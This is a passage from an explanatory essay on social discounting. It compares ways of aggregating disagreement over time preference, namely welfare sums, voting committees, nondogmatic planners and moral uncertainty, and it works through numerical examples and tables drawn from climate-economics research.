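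That planner must be fairly patient, for the same reason that a planner who gives children some direct weight is more patient than their parents. Suppose for simplicity that each generation lives for one year and that everyone discounts later generations' welfare at 5% a year. If the planner counted only the present generation's preferences, the next generation's welfare would get a weight of 0.952. A planner with a δ of 6% would give it only 0.943, which would require a negative weight on the next generation's own preferences. The planner's δ must therefore be below 5%.

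When people have different discount rates, how patient the planner must be depends on whether they also value consumption differently. If they all have the same utility function and the number of generations is finite, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. With citizens at 1% and 5%, the planner's discount rate δ can be anything below 5%. But suppose the patient citizen cares mostly about clean air and the impatient one mostly about roads. The weight on clean air in later years can then come only from people who care about clean air, so the planner must be more patient than they are. The same is true of roads, so the planner must be more patient than both citizens, with δ below 1%.

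Feng and Ke prove this for any group in which nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', if the horizon is long enough. They expect almost any real population to meet this condition, and they take the result as support for a δ near zero. But the result may support too strong a conclusion, because many economists already set δ at zero. To be more patient than they are, the planner would need a negative δ, which counts later people's welfare for more than that of people alive today.

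The planner may also have to overrule everyone alive. Suppose the present generation could give up 100 units so that people ten years from now gain 108. The patient citizen values the gain at 97.8 units today and the impatient one at 66.3, so both refuse. A planner with a δ of 0.5% values it at 102.7 and goes ahead. This is consistent with Feng and Ke's principle because the people who receive the 108 units favour it. Economists have long disagreed about whether a government may do this. Ramsey and Arrow thought later generations should count directly. Others, including Stephen Marglin, held that public decisions should reflect only the preferences of people now living.

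Critics can also object that the method counts later people's welfare twice, once because they value it themselves and again because earlier people care about them. Feng and Ke note that the economists Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway would leave such altruism out of the planner's calculation. Doing so would remove the result, because if each generation's function covered only its own consumption, a planner with any positive weights on the generations would respect every unanimous preference, however steeply the weights fell. The case for a low δ therefore depends on counting people's concern for their descendants as well as the descendants' own welfare. But Millner and Heal suggest that leaving altruism out may be paternalistic if people are happier now because they expect their descendants to live well.

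### Averaging dates

The planner might also stop ranking uncertain prospects by expected utility. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study time lotteries, in which a fixed reward arrives at an uncertain date, such as the payoff from a research project that might succeed next year or in thirty years. For each lottery, they find the certain date each person would consider equally good. The planner then takes a weighted average of these dates.

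Suppose a reward will arrive either now or in a hundred years, with equal chances. The patient citizen values this as much as a certain reward in 38 years, and the impatient citizen as much as one in 14 years, so with equal weights the planner treats it as a reward in 26 years. Delaying everything by ten years makes both citizens' dates, and therefore their average, ten years later. The planner's ranking is thus stationary, without either citizen being a dictator. Mu and colleagues prove that averaging dates in this way, with a suitable discount rate, is the only method that is stationary and respects unanimous preferences over time lotteries.

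The drawback is that the planner violates the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility. Under this axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two equally good options leaves them equally good. The planner considers the lottery and a certain reward in 26 years equally good. But when each also includes an even chance of receiving the reward immediately, the version with the lottery is as good as a reward in 11.5 years, and the version with the certain date is as good as one in 10.7 years, so the planner prefers the certain date. If the immediate reward then fails to arrive, the planner is indifferent again. If the lottery were slightly better, the planner would first choose the certain date and then switch to the lottery, so a form of inconsistency returns when the planner learns how a gamble has turned out.

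Giving up expected utility also removes a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. And the method ranks only single rewards, but a planner usually has to compare costs and benefits spread over many years.

### Accepting some inconsistency

A planner may decide to tolerate inconsistency. Millner and Heal think it does little harm for small projects, because officials can work out the present value of each project when it comes up. They also think it is too demanding to expect people who live centuries apart to agree. Their argument is reasonable for a barrier that the government pays for and builds today, but less reassuring for a nuclear waste store that later governments must maintain.

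Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, keep part of stationarity by assuming that a project worth doing remains worth doing if it starts a period later. Under their rule, the planner calculates a project's value at every possible discount rate, adds a larger amount at rates that seem less credible, and uses the lowest result. If the planner also respects unanimous expert opinion, only the rates that some expert recommends affect the answer. In the exchange between years 50 and 60, a planner who found both citizens' rates fully credible would reject the exchange both today and in year 50, because the impatient citizen always values it below zero. But Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that the rule is still time inconsistent in general.

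For large decisions, such as how much a whole economy should save, a planner has to anticipate what later planners will do. The usual approach is to treat all the planners as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a policy that no planner wants to depart from if the others follow it. Millner and Heal find that the outcome can be inefficient, because no planner can make their successors follow a better path even when every planner can see one. This is one reason to consider committees that hold a new vote in each period.

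An equilibrium policy may also be hard to find in a usable form. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm whose shareholders discount at different rates. A simple policy would be to pay out any cash above a fixed level and keep the rest. If the planner averages the shareholders' valuations, there is exactly one level that later planners would also choose, and it rises with the share of patient investors in the paper's numerical examples. But under some more cautious ways of combining the valuations, including averaging their logarithms, the planner would at some point want to depart from any fixed level.

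## Deciding by vote

A planner could also let people vote instead of looking for the right welfare formula. Many political philosophers hold that when citizens disagree about justice, a government should act on the result of a procedure that treats them fairly, a position called democratic proceduralism. Someone who thinks δ should be zero might then have a reason to accept the discount rate that won, even though they lost the vote.

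### An equal say

Waldron (2006), a legal philosopher, imagines a citizen who must obey a law that she reasonably believes is wrong, despite others' attempts to persuade her. She asks why these particular legislators got to decide, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't count for more. Waldron's answer to the first question is that she had the same vote as everyone else in electing them. His answer to the second is that majority rule favours no outcome in advance and gives her opinion as much weight as possible while weighing all opinions equally. He cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, in a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never counts extra support for an option against it.

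The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on what he calls public equality. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that people have an interest in being able to see that others are treating them as equals, because they disagree about justice and know that their own judgement may be faulty or biased. When people have an equal say in decisions, everyone can see it. If a planner imposes a δ of zero, citizens who disagree can see only that the planner's judgement counted instead of theirs, even if the planner is right.

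This argument doesn't automatically extend to a committee of experts. Waldron points out that supreme court judges also decide by majority, although they represent nobody and so have no moral claim to an equal say. Economists who advise a finance ministry seem to have no such claim either, so their vote needs another defence. One option is Condorcet's jury theorem, which is relevant only if there is a correct δ to find. It shows that a group's majority vote is more reliable than its average member if that member is right more than half the time. For example, if three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority will be right 65% of the time.

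In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) rejects an earlier step in Waldron's reasoning, that government must stay neutral between people merely because they disagree. The objection has some force here, because people also disagree about whether those not yet born should count in public decisions, and a vote among the living is hardly neutral on that question.

### Voting on whole plans

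Suppose three people vote on how much their society should consume in each of three periods. The first cares only about the present period, the second halves the weight on welfare with each period that passes, and the third weighs all periods equally. Jackson and Yariv give an example of this kind, here with round numbers and with welfare equal to consumption:

| Plan | Consumption in each period | Value to the impatient voter | Value to the middle voter | Value to the patient voter |
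|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| B | 104, 76, 124 | 104 | 173 | 304 |
| C | 108, 76, 112 | 108 | 174 | 296 |

The impatient and patient voters prefer B to A, the impatient and middle voters prefer C to B, and the middle and patient voters prefer A to C, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the group votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

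Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some difficulty of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. If a method always produces a consistent ranking for the group, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, then it makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

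Votes about discounting have the same problem, even though the three voters differ in only one number and the middle voter looks like a natural compromise. Jackson and Yariv show that, unless the choice of plans is severely restricted, every non-dictatorial voting method that respects unanimity produces cycles. Even the middle voter's favourite plan can lose to one that moves consumption from the middle period to the first and last, because both other voters may prefer it.

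### One year at a time

The cycles disappear if people vote only on what to do now. In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) model a public asset, such as a national investment fund, that earns a constant return. At each date, a new committee decides how much to spend. Its members agree on η but not on δ, and they know that later committees will vote too.

The options on each ballot now lie along a line, from spending little to spending a lot. Each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median member's favourite then beats every alternative. If someone proposes spending more, the median member and everyone who wants to spend less form a majority against it.

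Millner and Heal work backwards from a fixed closing date. The median member wins the last vote. Members voting just before that can foresee the result, and their preferences about current spending are again single-peaked, so the median member wins that vote too. The same reasoning applies back to the present, and the result holds as the closing date moves further away. The committees therefore carry out the plan that the median member would have chosen alone. They stick to it because the median member discounts at a constant rate.

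When η is 1, each member wants to spend a yearly share of the fund equal to their own δ. This share doesn't depend on how quickly they expect later committees to spend, because a 1% larger fund always raises later consumption by 1%. If three members have values of δ of 0.5%, 1% and 6%, the committee therefore spends 1% of the fund a year.

### Voting compared with adding up

Now suppose each committee instead maximises a weighted sum of its members' welfare functions, with weights proportional to δ. The comparison depends on three averages of the members' rates:

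- Harmonic mean: 3 / (1/0.5 + 1/1 + 1/6) = 0.95%
- Median: 1%
- Arithmetic mean: (0.5 + 1 + 6) / 3 = 2.5%

If the first committee could commit all its successors to the plan of a single person with a constant δ, it would choose to spend 0.95%. But it controls only its own spending, and each committee that adds up its members' views spends 2.5%. Each committee wants to satisfy the impatient member in the near future and the patient ones later, but each starts from its own date, so the patient members are never satisfied. If the fund earns 2% a year, it shrinks to 61% of its original size in a century. With voting, it grows to 2.7 times its original size.

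Millner and Heal prove that voting does better by the committee's own measure whenever the median lies between the harmonic and arithmetic means, as it does here. The gain in this example is very large, equivalent to 95% more consumption in every year. However, it depends heavily on the weights. Their more general formula gives these results for the same three members:

| | Weights proportional to δ | Equal weights |
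|---|---|---|
| Rate the committee would fix for its successors | 0.95% | 0.63% |
| Rate when each committee adds up views | 2.5% | 0.95% |
| Rate when each committee votes | 1% | 1% |
| Effect of voting, by the committee's measure | 95% more consumption every year | 3% less consumption every year |

Equal weights give the patient member more influence over the sum, and voting then does slightly worse. Most members still prefer voting to adding up, namely those at 0.5% and 1% in the first case and those at 1% and 6% in the second. Millner and Heal show that a majority prefers voting whatever the weights, so a committee that votes on whether to keep voting will always keep it.

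They also apply the comparison to the rates economists recommended in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. The harmonic mean is almost zero, because so many respondents chose a δ at or near zero. The median is 0.53% and the arithmetic mean is 1.15%. With η at 1 and weights proportional to δ, voting therefore does better again. At 2% growth, the flood barrier is worth about $82,000 using the median and $45,000 using the mean. Millner and Heal suggest that a real vote might settle on a δ of about 0.5%, between Stern's value and Nordhaus's.

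If η is above 1, whether voting does better than adding up depends on the asset's return. In their calculations with the economists' answers, voting is very beneficial when the return is below about 2% a year, but adding up does better when the return is high enough. The model also assumes that the return is risk-free, that views have the same distribution on every committee, and that members correctly predict later votes. Voting can improve on adding up only because successive committees undo one another's plans. Millner and Heal show in their paper on collective choice over time that a planner who stayed consistent by shifting the weights over time would already reach the best outcome by the planner's own measure.

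### The experts' values in a climate model

Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, used the same survey to find what climate policy the economists' values would support. They started from DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, whose original version has an optimal policy that lets the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100. They updated the model's carbon cycle and its temperature response to emissions, raised the damage from 3°C of warming from 2.1% to 6.7% of world output, and assumed lower emissions of other greenhouse gases. They also limited how fast emissions could fall, but let technologies remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits starting in 2050 instead of 2160. Then they ran the model 173 times, once with each expert's δ and η.

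They summarised the results in two ways and connected both with theories of voting. For the median view, they ran the model with the median δ (0.5%) and the median η (1), as if the experts had voted on each value separately. For the median path, they took the median result of the 173 runs at each date, as if the experts had voted directly on the temperature or the carbon price.

| | Warming by 2100 | Carbon price in 2020, per ton of CO₂ | Emissions reach zero |
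|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's values, original model | 3.5°C | $37 | After 2100 |
| Nordhaus's values, updated model | 2.0°C | $82 | 2090 |
| Median path, updated model | 1.8°C | $119 | 2080 |
| Median view, updated model | 1.4°C | $208 | 2065 |

With the updated model, 76% of the experts' pairs of values lead to warming below 2°C in 2100, and 32% lead to warming below 1.5°C. So of the two limits in the Paris climate agreement, only the 2°C limit has majority support among the experts' values.

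Much of this support comes from the changes to the model. When Hänsel and colleagues updated only the carbon cycle, 7% of the same pairs kept warming below 2°C. The share rose to 23% with the new temperature response and to 48% with the higher damages. The experts' values did not change, so someone who doubts the new damage estimate or expects carbon removal to fail could accept the vote on values and still reject the temperature target. The model also ignores uncertainty and treats the world as a single average consumer.

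### Voting on δ and η together

The two medians differ by 0.4°C, and the carbon price is about 75% higher under the median view. The experts are the same in both cases, so the result of a vote depends on whether people vote on values or policies.

Voting separately on δ and η can produce a discount rate that most voters don't want. Imagine three voters: the first has δ = 0 and η = 2, the second has δ = 2% and η = 1, and the third has δ = 0 and η = 1. At 2% growth, the first two want a discount rate of 4% and the third wants 2%. If they vote on each parameter, δ = 0 and η = 1 both win by two votes to one. The Ramsey rule then gives 2%, which only the third voter wanted. If the flood barrier cost $50,000, the planner would build it because it is worth $138,000 at 2%, although the other two voters think it is worth only $19,800.

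Voting on the discount rate or on the barrier itself is therefore better, because people can use their own δ and η together. Millner and Heal regard the shared η as the main limitation of their analysis, but they note that their voting results also hold when members have different values of η, because the members vote on how much to spend. This works for one decision at a time, but if a government puts a carbon tax, a research budget and a sea wall to the vote as one package, the options no longer lie along a line and voting cycles can return.

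### Strength of feeling

A majority vote takes no account of how much people care or how far their views are from the median. If the most impatient member of the three-person committee had a δ of 60% instead of 6%, the vote would still give 1%. A committee that added up its members' views, with weights proportional to δ, would spend 20.5% of the fund a year. Ignoring extreme views can therefore leave more of the fund for the future. Voting also gives members less reason to exaggerate, since someone already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher rate.

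But voting can also harm future generations. A vote on the carbon price among the people in Dong, Tol and Wang's calculations would probably settle near their median of $7 per tonne of carbon, well below the average of $30.50. Voting makes policy more patient when a few very high discount rates would otherwise dominate the sum, and less patient when a few very high carbon costs would otherwise dominate it.

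The moral complaint, that voting ignores how much the outcome matters to each person, is more serious. A family that would lose its home to the sea has one vote, the same as a taxpayer who would save five pounds a year if the home were left unprotected. Waldron would reply that no method can give some opinions extra weight and still treat everyone's equally. A planner who tried to measure how much the outcome matters to people would also have to compare their welfare on one scale, which is as hard here as it is when adding up their views.

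Proceduralists accept limits on what majorities may decide. Waldron says the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on who goes overboard, although they may vote on whether to draw lots. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that the principle that gives democracy its authority also limits that authority. The limits he sets out in *The Constitution of Equality* include basic rights and a minimum standard of living, and a democracy also loses authority when the same minority is always outvoted. On this view, a majority may choose a general discount rate, but it has much less right to use that rate to abandon the people on one stretch of coast.

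### People who cannot vote

Future people have the strongest complaint against deciding by vote. In Waldron's account, a citizen can accept a law she dislikes because she had an equal say in it. That reason does not apply to someone born in 2100, who will live with today's decisions about carbon and nuclear waste without having had a vote.

A partial answer to the objection that future people can't vote today is that they will vote later. In Millner and Heal's model, every future committee controls its own spending, but it can spend only what earlier committees have left. Later voters also can't reverse the loss of an ice sheet.

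Another reply is that today's voters can act on behalf of later people. Millner and Heal treat each member's δ as an opinion about what is right for society, separate from that member's impatience about their own life. Surveys suggest that many people care about later generations. But Millner and Heal acknowledge that the future matters in their model only as far as present decision-makers care about it. The procedure therefore offers later people no protection if those decision-makers stop caring.

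A government could therefore appoint people to speak for the future. Suppose the committee with rates of 0.5%, 1% and 6% gained two delegates who used Stern's δ of 0.1%. The median would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and with η at 1 and growth at 2%, the barrier's value would rise from $52,000 to $85,000. Population size can't determine the right number of delegates, because future people may vastly outnumber the living, and proportional seats would then leave present citizens with almost no say.

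Real institutions of this kind have had much less power than a vote. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but appointed no successor after the first term ended in 2006. Hungary set up an ombudsman for future generations and within a few years merged the office into a general one. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule their decisions. Such offices can make officials explain how a decision will affect later people, but it is harder to tell whether they change many decisions. A majority of living voters, or their representatives, can also close them.

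## Planners who allow that they may change their minds

Adding up people's views and voting on them can both require people to accept a verdict they don't share. *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner 2020) proposes a theory in which no one imposes a verdict on the planners. Each planner keeps the δ and η they believe in, but accepts that they may change their mind and gives weight to what their later self would judge best. Millner calls such planners nondogmatic and proves that they all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future.

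### A judgement that includes later judgements

With two views, the simplest version of the theory is

V₁(t) = U₁(cₜ) + [(1 − p₁) × V₁(t+1) + p₁ × V₂(t+1)] / (1 + δ₁)

Here V₁(t) is the value of the future from year t onwards, as judged by a planner who holds view 1 in that year. U₁(cₜ) is the welfare from that year's consumption, measured with the planner's own η. The square brackets contain the value of all later years, averaged over the two views the planner might hold next year. V₂(t+1), the value as judged by a holder of view 2, is weighted by p₁, the probability that the planner will have changed to view 2 by then. V₁(t+1) is weighted by 1 − p₁. Dividing by 1 + δ₁ discounts this average at the planner's present rate. View 2 has a matching formula with its own δ and η, and a probability p₂ of changing to view 1.

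If p₁ is zero, the planner has an ordinary welfare function. Otherwise, the planner adopts all of the later self's judgement, including that self's δ and η and its chance of changing back.

These planners avoid the reversals that occur when a planner adds up views with fixed weights. Their plan sets out what to do under each view they may come to hold. Today's planner has already counted the later self's judgement, so neither has a reason to depart from the plan. Millner's general theory also allows direct weight on selves two or more years ahead, but Jaakkola and Millner (2022) prove in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* that only the version with direct weight on next year's selves alone is consistent over time. Even then, a planner who becomes impatient may cancel a project that a patient one began. The original plan allowed for this, but that does not protect the people affected, such as those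 who live beside a nuclear waste store.

### Why the views mix

Suppose one planner holds the patient view from the earlier examples (δ = 1%), another holds the impatient view (δ = 5%), and they agree about η. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a planner's view can change only once a decade, with a one in four chance each time, so it changes once every forty years on average.

Welfare ten years away is worth 0.905 of welfare today to the patient planner and 0.614 to the impatient one. To value welfare twenty years away, the patient planner starts with its value to their later self in ten years. That value will be 0.905 if they are still patient and 0.614 if not, so the weighted average is ¾ × 0.905 + ¼ × 0.614 = 0.832. Discounting this over the first decade at the planner's own rate gives 0.754. The impatient planner's average is 0.687, which discounts to 0.422 today. For thirty years,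 each planner averages 0.754 and 0.422 with the same weights as before and discounts the result over the first decade, which gives 0.607 for the patient planner and 0.310 for the impatient one.

| Years ahead | Patient planner's rate | Impatient planner's rate | Patient value ÷ impatient value | The same if views never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
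| 50 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.1 | 49 |
| 200 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.1 | 2,360 |

Both rates tend to 2.44%. After enough decades, each planner has had so many chances to change their mind that their starting view no longer affects how fast their valuation of future welfare falls. It still affects the level, so the patient planner values distant welfare about twice as highly as the impatient one, however far ahead they look. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, the flood barrier is worth $16,500 to the patient planner and $7,900 to the impatient one, compared with $52,000 and $1,150 if they could never change their minds.

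The agreed rate is a blend, whereas a planner who adds up views ends with the lowest rate in the group. Millner shows in the paper's online appendix that the agreed rate approaches the lowest rate as the chance of a change of view shrinks towards zero. If each planner in the example changed view only once in a thousand years, the agreed rate would be 1.1%, but they would take far longer to reach it. A century ahead, their rates would still be 1.1% and 4.4%. In the very long run, the patient planner would value welfare 47 times as highly as the impatient one, even though both used the same rate.

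As long as the economy grows, the lowest value of η eventually determines everyone's growth term, just as it does when a planner adds up views. Suppose a planner with an η of 2 sees a one in ten chance of holding an η of 0.05 a century from now. At 2% growth, an extra pound then is worth about 0.02 of a pound today under the first view and 0.90 under the second. The probability-weighted average is about 0.11, and roughly 85% of it comes from the second view. A very unusual opinion about inequality can therefore strongly affect how every planner values the distant future.

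### The economists' answers

Millner applied the theory to the 173 complete answers in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. In the calculation, an economist who changes view is equally likely to move to any of the other 172 answers, so more economists move to common views than to rare ones. Millner and Heal report that even if economists change their views about once in forty years, the range of recommended discount rates narrows very substantially at medium and long horizons.

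In an earlier draft, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner considers a more open-minded case in which each economist gives their own view 90% of the weight on later judgements, equivalent to changing their mind about once in ten years. Disagreement about the discount rate then falls more than eightfold at horizons beyond fifty years. The spread of present values falls about twentyfold for a project whose benefits mostly arrive after sixty years. For one whose benefits arrive early, it falls by about two thirds, but only if the economists give all 173 views equal weight, which would require a great deal of humility.

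The theory helps less with the many public projects that pay off within twenty to fifty years. In the two-planner example, being open to change hardly narrows the gap at twenty years. Jaakkola and Millner find a similar pattern when they simulate the economists' views with one change in forty years. Each planner's discount rate ten years ahead still depends mostly on their present view. By fifty years, the planners largely agree on the part of the rate that comes from growth and η, and most of the remaining disagreement is about δ. The planners with the highest values of δ stay furthest apart, and they care least about the distant years in which everyone's rates converge.

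These calculations assume that the economists had not already allowed for a change of mind when they answered. If someone believed in a δ of zero but reported 0.5% out of modesty, the calculations would count that allowance twice. The figure of one change in forty years is also an assumption, not an estimate of how often economists revise their values, though Jaakkola and Millner consider it conservative.

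### The social cost of carbon

Agreement about the distant future should matter most for climate policy, because much of the damage comes late. Jaakkola and Millner tested this with a version of Nordhaus's DICE model in which warming depends only on total emissions to date. They sorted the 173 answers into ten clusters and ran the model once for each, as if a planner with those values were setting policy.

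When the planners could not change their minds, their estimates of the social cost of carbon in 2015 ran from $3 to $459 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With one change of view in forty years, they ran from $27 to $126, so the range was about a fifth as wide. Jaakkola and Millner also looked for the narrowest range that covered 90% of the economists:

| Average time between changes of view | Social cost of carbon, per tonne of CO₂ | Reduction in the width of the range |
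|---|---|---|
| Never | $13 to $459 | |
| 80 years | $61 to $166 | 4.2-fold |
| 40 years | $68 to $126 | 7.7-fold |
| 20 years | $72 to $105 | 13.6-fold |
| 10 years | $76 to $96 | 22.4-fold |

Much of the narrowing comes from a single cluster, with a δ of 0.4% and an η of 0.4, which accounts for the $459. Its carbon cost is extreme, but its values are not unusual, since it is the fourth largest of the ten clusters. Planners with a high η move the other way. They allow that they may later care less about inequality between generations, so they want to save more for the future, partly by emitting less.

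Allowing for changes of view can also reverse which planner has the higher carbon cost. Suppose one planner has a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.8, and another has a δ of 2.3% and an η of 0.8. At 2% growth, their discount rates are 5.1% and 3.9%, so the first has the lower carbon cost if neither allows for a change of view. If they allow for one change in eighty years, the first has the higher cost, because their lower δ gives more weight to the distant years, when a low η matters most.

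Planners who allow that they may change their minds don't always agree more closely. If two planners with different values happen to arrive at the same carbon cost, allowing for a change of mind will make their costs differ. Jaakkola and Millner therefore treat the fivefold reduction as a result about these particular answers, not a general law. However, the results were very similar when they made planners much more likely to move to a nearby view than to a remote one.

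The problem of scale also applies here, since a planner who mixes V₁ and V₂ has to measure them in the same units. With different values of η, the results depend on the units chosen for consumption. Jaakkola and Millner chose units in which an extra bit of consumption today is worth about the same to every planner, which is reasonable but not the only option. And when a government has narrowed its options for a carbon price to between $27 and $126, whoever is in office still has to choose one, because the theory doesn't determine which price in that range to set.

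### Planners who rule a view out

Some people are certain that they will never accept a δ of 5%. Millner's proof can cover many of them, because it is enough for the views to form a loop. For example, a planner with a δ of 0 may rule out 5% as long as they could come to accept 2%, a planner at 2% could come to accept 5%, and a planner at 5% could come to accept 0. Each view then influences the others, either directly or through the views in between.

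If one planner will never change, the result depends on which planner it is. In the two-planner example, if the patient planner is immovable and the impatient one keeps a one in four chance of changing each decade, both rates still tend to 1%. If instead the impatient planner is immovable, their rate stays at 5% for ever and the patient planner's rate climbs to almost 4%. The patient planner expects to become impatient sooner or later and never to change back, so their openness greatly reduces the weight they give distant generations, without producing agreement.

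Milder stubbornness has a similar effect. If the patient planner has a 5% chance per decade of changing their mind and the impatient one has a 25% chance, the agreed rate is 1.3%. If the two chances are swapped, it is 3.2%. People who want to influence the result therefore have a reason to present themselves as hard to persuade. Both planners must also use the same pair of chances. If each assumed the pair that favours their own view, the patient planner would arrive at 1.3% and the impatient one at 3.2%, and they would then be disagreeing about who is more likely to change their mind.

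### Giving weight to a view one thinks mistaken

A planner who sets δ at zero because being born later seems morally irrelevant may well expect to think differently after ten years in a finance ministry. It is hard to see why that prediction about themselves should be a reason to care less about people born in 2150. Similarly, someone who expected to become prejudiced against foreigners would not start treating them slightly worse in anticipation.

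Millner argues that planners should be humble about their moral judgements. Jaakkola and Millner apply the theory only to views that are "normatively plausible", and say that planners can recognise another view as potentially legitimate while still arguing for their own. This is persuasive for a planner who sets δ at 0 and might move to 0.5%, but much less so for values as high as 8%. The calculations nevertheless include every view in the survey.

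The earlier draft gives a different reason, which fits governments better. In that draft, the later judgements belong to other people, the experts who will advise in future years, and today's experts give them weight to avoid being paternalistic. A finance minister knows that a successor may see things differently, but V₂ includes the successor's opinion about how to treat people born even later, and overruling that opinion isn't paternalism in the usual sense. A minister can also plan around what successors are likely to do, as the members of Millner and Heal's committees do, without counting the successors' judgement as part of what makes a future good.

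So humility seems the better defence, but it fits the formula badly. A humble planner would give weight to the chance that another view of δ is correct, and that chance is the same whether the welfare in question is ten years away or two hundred. In the formula, other views have no influence on the first step and gain it only as the horizon lengthens, which is why the two planners disagree as much as ever about welfare ten years away.

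## Treating disagreement as moral uncertainty

A planner who doubts their own view of δ can account for that doubt even if they never expect to change their mind. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know all the effects of the tax, which would make people alive now worse off and future people better off on balance. But they don't know whether they ought to impose it, because they don't know how to weigh the two groups' interests. On this approach, they should divide their confidence among the moral views they find plausible, giving each a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1), and take all of those views into account.

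Suppose a project costs 100 units of welfare now and yields 200 units in 50 years. If δ should be zero, the project is 100 units better than doing nothing. If δ should be 3%, the later gain is worth 46 units today, so the project is 54 units worse. The planner knows these figures and has credence 0.4 in the zero view and 0.6 in the 3% view.

Some philosophers think the planner's credences don't matter. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if an action is morally required, people should do it, however unsure they are. So if δ should be zero, the planner should build. She argues that if what people should do depended on their moral beliefs, believing a false moral view would excuse them for acting on it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. But they think the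 case is different when someone has studied all the evidence and arguments and still can't tell which view is right. Harman may be right about what the planner ought to do in some ideal sense, but a planner who doesn't know the right δ can't follow the instruction to use it.

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on the view with the highest credence. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. Under this rule, the planner uses 3% and rejects the project. The rule's main attraction is that the planner never has to compare amounts of value across views, which Gustafsson and Torpman think is impossible.

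MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how finely the planner divides the views. Suppose the planner realises that the 3% view is three separate views, with rates of 2.9%, 3% and 3.1%, and gives each a credence of 0.2. The project is a mistake on all three, but the zero view now has the highest credence of any single view, so the planner builds the project.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two views count as one if the planner is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This makes the problem worse, because a planner could face a project that is worthwhile at 2.9% but not at 3%, so those rates count as separate views. A planner with a credence of 2% in zero and 1% in each of 98 positive rates would have to follow the zero view, even on a project that would be a mistake at every other rate. Zero is also the most common rate among economists who work on discounting,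 though a majority don't favor it.

The planner could instead pick the option most likely to be right. Rejecting the project has a 60% chance of being right however the planner divides the views, so this rule avoids the problem. But it still ignores the size of the gains and losses. If the project yielded 400 units instead of 200, it would be worth +300 on the zero view and −9 on the 3% view, and the planner would still reject it.

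### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. They use the word choiceworthiness for the strength of the reasons to choose an option, according to a given view. The planner multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. For the project, this gives

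0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−54.4) = +7.4

Doing nothing scores zero, so the planner builds the project despite thinking it is probably a mistake. The planner would make the same decision with any credence above about 35% in the zero view. The formula is a weighted sum, like the one Harsanyi's theorem supports, but here the weights represent how likely each view is to be correct.

The main argument for the rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way and should treat moral uncertainty the same. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat any creature that counts as a person but unsure whether chickens do. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes a creature a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat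 chicken, which seems absurd. Similarly, a planner who feels that welfare in 2200 should count for less may not know whether they doubt that people will still exist then or think that welfare matters less simply because it comes later.

Moral truths, if there are any, couldn't have been otherwise, unlike the weather, but we can still assign probabilities to moral claims, as we can to mathematical ones. For example, if you haven't worked out the thousandth digit of π, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

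The rule can also favour an option that isn't best on any view. In another of the book's cases, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. A third, which is slightly wrong either way, seems the sensible choice. Suppose our planner could build a smaller project that costs 30 units and yields 120. It is worth +90 on the zero view and −3 on the 3% view, so it isn't the best option on either view, but its expected choiceworthiness is +34.4, compared with +7.4 for the original project.

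Critics complain that the rule demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income, and the rule might oblige someone with even a modest credence in his view to do so. The zero view raises a similar worry, since it can require heavy saving for later generations. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice. If a view's demands make it less plausible, the planner should already have a lower credence in it and has no reason to mark it down again when deciding.

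### Comparing value across views

The figure of +7.4 depends on assuming that a unit of welfare today has the same value on both views. Suppose the planner instead assumes that a unit of welfare in year 50 has the same value on both. On the 3% view, the 100 units given up today are equivalent to 438 units in year 50, so the project is worth 200 − 438 = −238. It is still worth +100 on the zero view, so its expected choiceworthiness is −103 and the planner rejects it. The only change is that every value on the 3% view is 4.4 times as large, which doesn't affect the ranking of any two options on that view.

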